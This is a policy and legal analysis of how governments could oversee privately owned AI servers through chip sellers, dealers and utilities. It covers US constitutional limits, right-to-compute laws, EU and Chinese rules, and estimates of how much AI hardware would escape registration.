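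A president who acted without any statute would be in an even weaker position. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power.

### What Congress and the states have done

Recent American AI laws mostly concern developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Requirements on these subjects place no duties on server dealers.

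A draft federal bill released in June also focuses on developers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and reports a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about advanced AI. Read literally, the ban covers laws about building models, so a state could probably still require dealers to record server sales.

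Congress had not agreed on a federal AI standard by early December. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called on AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate legislation (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith thinks this could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). A strict duty on hardware sellers therefore looks unlikely in the next two years unless the president changes his mind.

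### The right to compute

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). It built on a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining (Pluribus News, *Montana Emerges as Tech Policy Leader*).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and such laws often fail it. The Act covers hardware, software and algorithms, and it counts permits and tests as restrictions.

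The bill originally required "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure that AI controls. Legislators replaced this with a requirement for a risk management policy, which the operator can write after it starts using the system. The Act sets no deadline or penalty.

Ohio is considering a similar bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

| | Montana's Act | Ohio's bill |
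|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Owning and using computing resources for lawful purposes | Lawful use, development, deployment and possession |
| Whom it restrains | State and local government | State agencies and local government, but not the legislature |
| Grounds it lists for restrictions | Risk policies for critical infrastructure, fraud and deception, harmful deepfakes, nuisances from data centres | Reliable critical infrastructure, fraud and deception, harmful deepfakes, nuisances, public employees' use of AI |
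| Position | In force since April 2025 | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |

The compelling interests in both lists are examples, so a government could argue for others, such as preventing cyberattacks. The Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House as of August.

New Hampshire legislators have tried twice to establish a right to compute. The House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, after a committee voted 17–0 against it (Cornerstone's *CACR6*). An ordinary bill then passed the House, but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law (New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), a critical account by a group that defends local government, also lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia. It traces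 most of these measures to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation.

Supporters of right-to-compute laws have private deployments in mind. Barkley and Chinault, in *right to compute explained*, give the example of a family that needs special approval because its home server or local AI system is "too powerful". They want governments to punish harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone. LSSC objects that the laws would make towns meet a very high legal standard whenever they tried to restrict AI.

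The Act would make it hard for the city of Billings to require a permit for the firm's server. Requiring the firm to register the server might not count as a restriction if the firm could still use it freely, though no court appears to have decided this. The right to compute limits only state and local government, so the dealer could still refuse the sale. A later Montana legislature could repeal the Act. Federal law overrides it, so it gives private owners little protection from Congress or BIS, the bodies most likely to impose a nationwide duty on chip sellers.

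### Is running a model speech?

Montana's legislators based their Act partly on freedom of expression, and an owner could make a similar argument under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

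Running a model is less like speech than publishing code is, since a server can run the model without anyone reading the weights. The model's output looks more like speech, but its legal status is uncertain. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

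The firm's best argument may be that a server its engineers use to write reports is a tool for the firm's own speech, like a printing press. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The firm could argue that a special licence for AI servers is just as objectionable. The government could answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises.

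How these precedents apply to AI hardware is conjecture. A rule based on a machine's memory or speed would probably survive a court challenge if the government had good evidence of a danger. A rule that banned model output on certain subjects would be much more likely to be struck down, because it would regulate content.

### When a seller's report becomes a search

A dealer that notices something suspicious and calls the police has not carried out a government search under the Fourth Amendment. A dealer's investigation can count as a government search if a law requires it.

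Requiring a seller to report its own business records has fairly strong legal support. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a duty to report large cash transactions. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by his bank. A law that made dealers report each buyer's name and address and the hardware's serial numbers would be much like these banking rules.

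A law that let police inspect dealers' server records on demand would need to give dealers a chance to contest the demand before complying. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any officer who asked. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because it gave hotels no such chance.

Continuous monitoring would be riskier still. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for a week of phone location records, even though the phone company already held them. A chip that reported its workload every hour might reveal about as much about a person at home, though it would reveal less about a business. Courts have drawn a similar distinction in the meter-privacy cases.

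If Congress went further and required Nvidia to scan the firm's prompts for signs of crime, Nvidia would probably be acting for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them, though it found the tests reasonable. Federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring online services to report the images they find but not to look for them, and courts have mostly treated voluntary scanning as private. Under a similar law, a seller that never sees the prompts would have nothing to report.

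### Would disabling a server be a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court held that this requirement covers movable goods as well as land. If officials took the firm's $500,000 server for their own use, the government would almost certainly have to pay for it.

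An order that switched the server off but left it in the building is harder to classify. Courts usually treat a limit on use as regulation, which only sometimes requires the government to pay the owner. To decide whether it must, they consider the owner's financial loss, the expectations behind the investment and the nature of the government's action. The Supreme Court remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

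The federal ban on bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, is a useful comparison. From 2019, owners had to destroy or surrender the devices without payment. An appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021 because machine guns were already illegal and the owners' rights had always been subject to that law. (The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 on the separate ground that bump stocks did not meet the legal definition of a machine gun.) The Billings firm would have a better claim than the bump stock owners, because no law restricted AI servers when it bought one.

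Even where no payment is due, the owner normally has a right to be heard. *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) struck down state laws that let creditors have household goods seized without a prior hearing. The government can act before a hearing in a real emergency, but a remote shut-off triggered automatically by a missed report would be hard to defend as an emergency measure.

### How Europe and China divide responsibility

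If the Billings firm were in Lyon, the EU's AI Act would treat it as a "deployer", meaning somebody who uses an AI system under their own authority and not for purely personal purposes. The Act bans deployers from some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and gives them further duties if the use is high-risk, for instance in recruitment. Supplying a bare server does not make a company a provider or a deployer, so a dealer in Lyon has no duty under the Act to ask what the machine will run.

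An owner who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the eight-accelerator machine in the earlier calculation would need about 13 years at full speed to reach that threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning on a private server will therefore almost never trigger these duties.

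China controls AI services more tightly, but its main rules also exclude much private use. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public but exempt companies and research institutes that use a model only internally. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. BOE's factory model appears to be exempt if the company doesn't offer it to the public.

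Chinese suppliers have more duties than European ones, though these duties come from telecommunications and cybersecurity law. A firm that sells colocation needs a government licence, companies that provide internet access must verify customers' identities, and network operators must give the police technical assistance. Chinese authorities could add AI checks to this system more quickly than an American agency could introduce similar checks. If a factory owns its building and keeps its server offline, the authorities would still have no colocation provider to question.

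### What a legislature would have to enact

Congress probably has the constitutional power to regulate even a home server. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let it ban cannabis that patients grew for their own medical use, because home growing could affect the national market. Before a vendor could oversee a domestic owner, a statute would need to:

1. Define a duty or offence that the vendor can recognise, such as selling an unregistered server above a certain amount of memory. "Dangerous AI" is too vague for a dealer to apply.
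2. Name the firms it binds and specify what each must record, report or refuse.
3. Put a matching duty on owners, since vendors have no continuing contact with most machines they have already sold.
4. Require a warrant for prompts and other private data, and let vendors challenge demands for their records.
5. Provide notice, a hearing and a rule on compensation before anyone disables a machine, with a narrow exception for emergencies.
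6. Protect firms that comply in good faith from lawsuits, and state which conflicting duties give way, including a utility's duty to serve.

A state could enact much of this within its borders, but buyers could order from a dealer in another state. A federal law that only required sellers to keep and report sales records would be the easiest to defend in court, because it resembles banking rules the Supreme Court has upheld. Each further power, from monitoring use to switching machines off, would need stronger evidence of harm and rest on less settled law.

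## How much private AI would stay out of suppliers' reach?

If Congress made every dealer record server sales from January 2027, the records would leave out machines sold earlier and any below the size set in the law. Nobody has counted private AI servers, so an estimate of the gap must start from the world's total stock of AI chips.

### The world's stock of AI chips

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch also counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

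Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, its raw computing power more recently grew 2.6 times in a year, and its capacity to run AI agents grew faster. If it keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The remaining quarter or so belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and private operators, among others, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't fully break it down. Private deployments must therefore account for less than a quarter of dedicated AI chips, and probably far less.

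Even a small share could be a lot of machines. A server with eight B300s has about as much computing power as 20 H100s, so 1% of the 2025 stock would equal 10,000 such servers, each able to run Kimi K3.

Suppliers' reach depends as much on where the hardware is as on who owns it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Export controls, the most developed rules for sellers, therefore do little to regulate how people use most of the world's AI hardware.

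China's share by location is higher than its share by ownership partly because the ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and would fill more than 80,000 servers with eight H100s each.

### Consumer machines

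Epoch counts only dedicated AI chips, so its totals leave out gaming cards and ordinary computers. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million personal computers a year.

Few of these machines can run a 32-billion-parameter model, which needs a card with plenty of memory. But a card with 8 GB can hold a 12-billion-parameter model quantized to four bits, and many ordinary laptops can run smaller models.

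Consumer hardware adds less to the world's computing power than these numbers suggest. A million RTX 5090s, among the fastest gaming cards, would equal about 420,000 H100s, or 2% of the 2025 stock. They could also give a million people a private model about as good as the best commercial ones of a year or so earlier. A register of all these owners would list a million people, nearly all of them gamers.

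### Chips sold before a rule

While sales are growing quickly, chips sold before a rule soon become a small part of the total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the whole stock keeps growing at that rate, the share that predates a rule after *t* years is:

older share = 1 ÷ 2.5^*t*

Chips sold before January 2027 would make up 40% of the stock a year later, 16% after two years and about 6% after three.

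In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that rules need to cover only new chips, because the share of chips they don't cover will shrink. The Montreal Protocol similarly took many years to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer.

The comparison with ozone-depleting gases fits total computing power well but a single private server poorly. Damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of gas released, so an old refrigerator mattered less and less. Somebody can use an old server to help commit a crime no matter how many registered servers exist. The 50 million H100-equivalents sold before 2027 would also still exist, except any that had broken down or been scrapped.

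AI chips stay useful for years. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. By that measure, the H100, released in 2022, should be leaving frontier training about now. Some owners will probably sell theirs, and a large supply of used servers would suit private buyers.

Better models also make old hardware more capable. In 2024, the owner of a server with eight H200s might have run Meta's Llama 3.1, then one of the best open models. The same machine can now hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3.

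Most older chips belong to large companies that a government could easily find and require to register. The harder cases are machines that those companies have already sold and machines that small firms bought with no central record.

### A fixed threshold catches less each year

A size limit also weakens as AI becomes more efficient. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Suppose the law requires registration of any system with at least 72 GB300s, a full rack, and that a worrying capability needs exactly that many today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, then:

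chips needed after *t* years = 72 ÷ *f*^*t*

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years | Racks needed today to match one rack in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 36 chips | 18 chips | 9 chips | 8 |
| 3 times | 24 chips | 8 chips | 3 chips | 27 |
| 6 times | 12 chips | 2 chips | 1 chip | 216 |

In every row, somebody who wants only this capability will be able to stay below the limit within a year. At the middle rate, the capability fits on an eight-accelerator server after two years. The limit would still apply to a company that buys a whole rack to serve many users.

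The table is only a rough guide to inference, because the estimates mainly describe training. The hardware a private operator needs depends more on memory, and the leading open models have been growing. Kimi K2 had about one trillion parameters in 2025, compared with 2.8 trillion for K3. A buyer who wants the newest model may therefore need a bigger machine each year, while one content with last year's performance needs a smaller one.

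Falling prices suggest that inference is also quickly becoming more efficient. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only a factor of two over that period. The rest must come from smaller models, better software and competition between providers. The price data don't separate these causes, so we can't use them to work out how many fewer chips the work required.

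The unit of measurement also matters, because a limit on calculation speed or memory accounts for faster chips, while a limit on electricity does not. Epoch finds that the computing AI chips do per watt doubles about every 2.7 years. After three years at the table's middle rate, a 140-kilowatt system could match what takes nearly 60 racks today.

A government could decide that some older capabilities no longer matter, rather than lower the limit every year. That makes sense for finding software flaws if defenders have already used better models to fix them. It makes less sense for help with a biological weapon, because people can't be protected from a virus the way software can be patched.

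### What still needs a large cluster

How many agents someone can run still depends on how much hardware they have. At 300 to 600 agents per rack, a million agents would need between 1,700 and 3,300 racks, drawing 230 to 470 megawatts. No one could install that much without chip sellers, builders and the local utility knowing.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on request length. One server with eight B300s makes up about a millionth of that stock, so it could produce 500 to 20,000 tokens per second. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the server could run between 10 and 400 agents. This is a useful amount of labour for a company or a criminal group, but it is tiny compared with what a large AI company has.

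The largest sites are also pulling further ahead. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. In three years, a private rack bought today will have a much smaller fraction of the largest site's computing power.

The best models don't stay out of private operators' reach for long, because large companies publish some of them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early that year. Owners of large clusters still have a lead of some months and can run far more agents. Overseeing large buyers is therefore still worthwhile against harms that require many agents, but it offers little protection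 against someone who needs only one good answer from a model.

### Chips, power and sites outside the usual chain

American rules are weakest for chips that American companies don't design. Huawei made roughly 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025. Epoch AI found that by early 2026 Huawei was supplying China with more computing power than Nvidia, measured by the chips' rated speed. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. But the US can't ask Huawei for its customer list, and Nvidia's tracking tool doesn't cover Huawei's chips.

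The gap is still small outside China. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Huawei and other Chinese companies could not meet demand at home or abroad because controls on chipmaking equipment limited their production. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Few private operators outside China are likely to buy Huawei's chips while Chinese customers want all the chips Huawei can make. That could change if production grows, or if tracking and licences make American chips less attractive.

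Generating electricity on site makes it even harder for the utility to tell how much power an owner's machines use. A factory with its own gas generator, or a farm with solar panels and batteries, takes less from the grid than its machines use. Running a server with eight B300s on solar power alone would take about 80 kilowatts of panels in a sunny place, enough to cover a basketball court, plus batteries for the night. Most owners would find it easier to use grid power. Generators at large sites also attract attention. In 2025, environmental campaigners used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis.

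Operators can also spread inference over many small sites. Training one large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, but copies of a finished model can answer requests independently. Ten servers in ten offices can therefore handle about as many requests as ten in one room, provided each site has enough memory for a whole copy. No landlord or utility would see more than one of the servers, but a seller who supplied all ten would see the total, which is a good reason to count purchases by owner rather than by building.

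Ansari thinks an international agreement would be best at monitoring inference that crosses borders, because the participating countries could compare their observations. But this would depend on reliable location checks in the chips, and it would miss a group of servers that never sends traffic abroad.

### Is hardware still the right place to regulate?

Lee Alexander argued in a 2026 article that highly capable open-weight models have made control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete. As Ansari summarises the argument, people can now run such models in too many places for a few cloud providers to control their use. According to an analysis published by Lawfare, three years of restrictions on chip exports did not give the US a lasting lead over China, and the gap narrowed. The analysis also reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter,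 a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

The OpenRouter figure also counts against the claim that open weights have escaped oversight. Requests on OpenRouter go to companies that host the models, and a government can regulate those companies, so the figure shows that open models are popular but not that people run them privately. Alexander's reasoning is stronger against oversight by cloud providers than against oversight by chip makers, of which there are still few. Ansari draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that hardware is the only place left for controls when no platform stands between the owner and the model.

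Gomes thinks restricting open weights without governing the hardware would move the risk elsewhere, because users who lost access would turn to informal channels, foreign clouds or providers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less. Gomes is especially concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs, so open models may be the only advanced AI that some governments can run themselves.

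Gomes' evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Some buyers smuggle chips to get around limits on them, and a Gartner survey found that 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees used prohibited public AI tools. Neither case involves a restriction on open weights, but the prediction is still plausible because anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep using it.

Gomes would start with three rules for chips that can attest to what they run. Owners would log large training runs, tie each copy of a highly capable model to an approved machine, and have the hardware check in regularly. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some functions but keep working. The logging rule doesn't cover ordinary inference, and the rule on copies would be almost impossible to apply to weights that people have already downloaded to older machines.

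Other researchers want registration to start at very small clusters. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement under which governments would register and monitor any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, suggested a lower limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

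The 16-chip limit would cover a server with eight B300s, which calculates about as fast as 20 H100s. It would not cover a server with eight H200s, which is about as fast as eight H100s, even though that server can hold the compressed copy of Kimi K3. MIRI mainly aims to prevent dangerous training, and calculation speed is a more sensible measure for training than for inference.

The number of registrations would probably be manageable. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five American giants and Chinese companies had about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Even if they had divided all of these into clusters of just over 16, they would have had about 300,000 clusters to register, far fewer than the number of cars in most countries. Inspecting the clusters would be much harder than registering them, and their number would rise as owners acquired more chips.

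MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, to keep thresholds from eroding. A fixed limit would last longer if algorithms stopped improving, but governments would have to control what scientists study and publish, which is far more intrusive than recording who owns a server. The case for restricting research depends on accepting MIRI's view of the danger, whereas a government could want a register simply to help investigate crimes.

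### Coverage by supplier and size

The table assumes that a new law requires each supplier to record and report what it normally learns about customers in its own country, and that no chip reports its own use.

| Supplier | Desktop machine | Server with eight accelerators | Full rack | Cluster of 25 megawatts or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Knows which distributors and manufacturers it supplied | Has serial numbers, but may not know the owner | Often knows the server maker and first buyer | Usually deals with the buyer or its main supplier |
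| Server maker or dealer | Sees an ordinary retail sale | Knows the first buyer, but not later ones unless owners report resales | Knows the first buyer and usually the installation site | Knows the buyer, site and delivery schedule |
| Colocation provider | Not involved | Knows the tenant and its power use, if the server is in a shared data centre | The same, and more likely to be involved | Knows the tenant if the owner rents the building |
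| Electricity utility | Sees nothing distinctive | May see a large new load, but not its purpose | Sees a load like a supermarket's | Plans the connection in advance |
| What all of them could miss | Almost every private use of AI | Used, smuggled and older servers, especially on the owner's premises | Some used or foreign-made racks in the owner's building | Very little of the hardware, but most of what it is used for |
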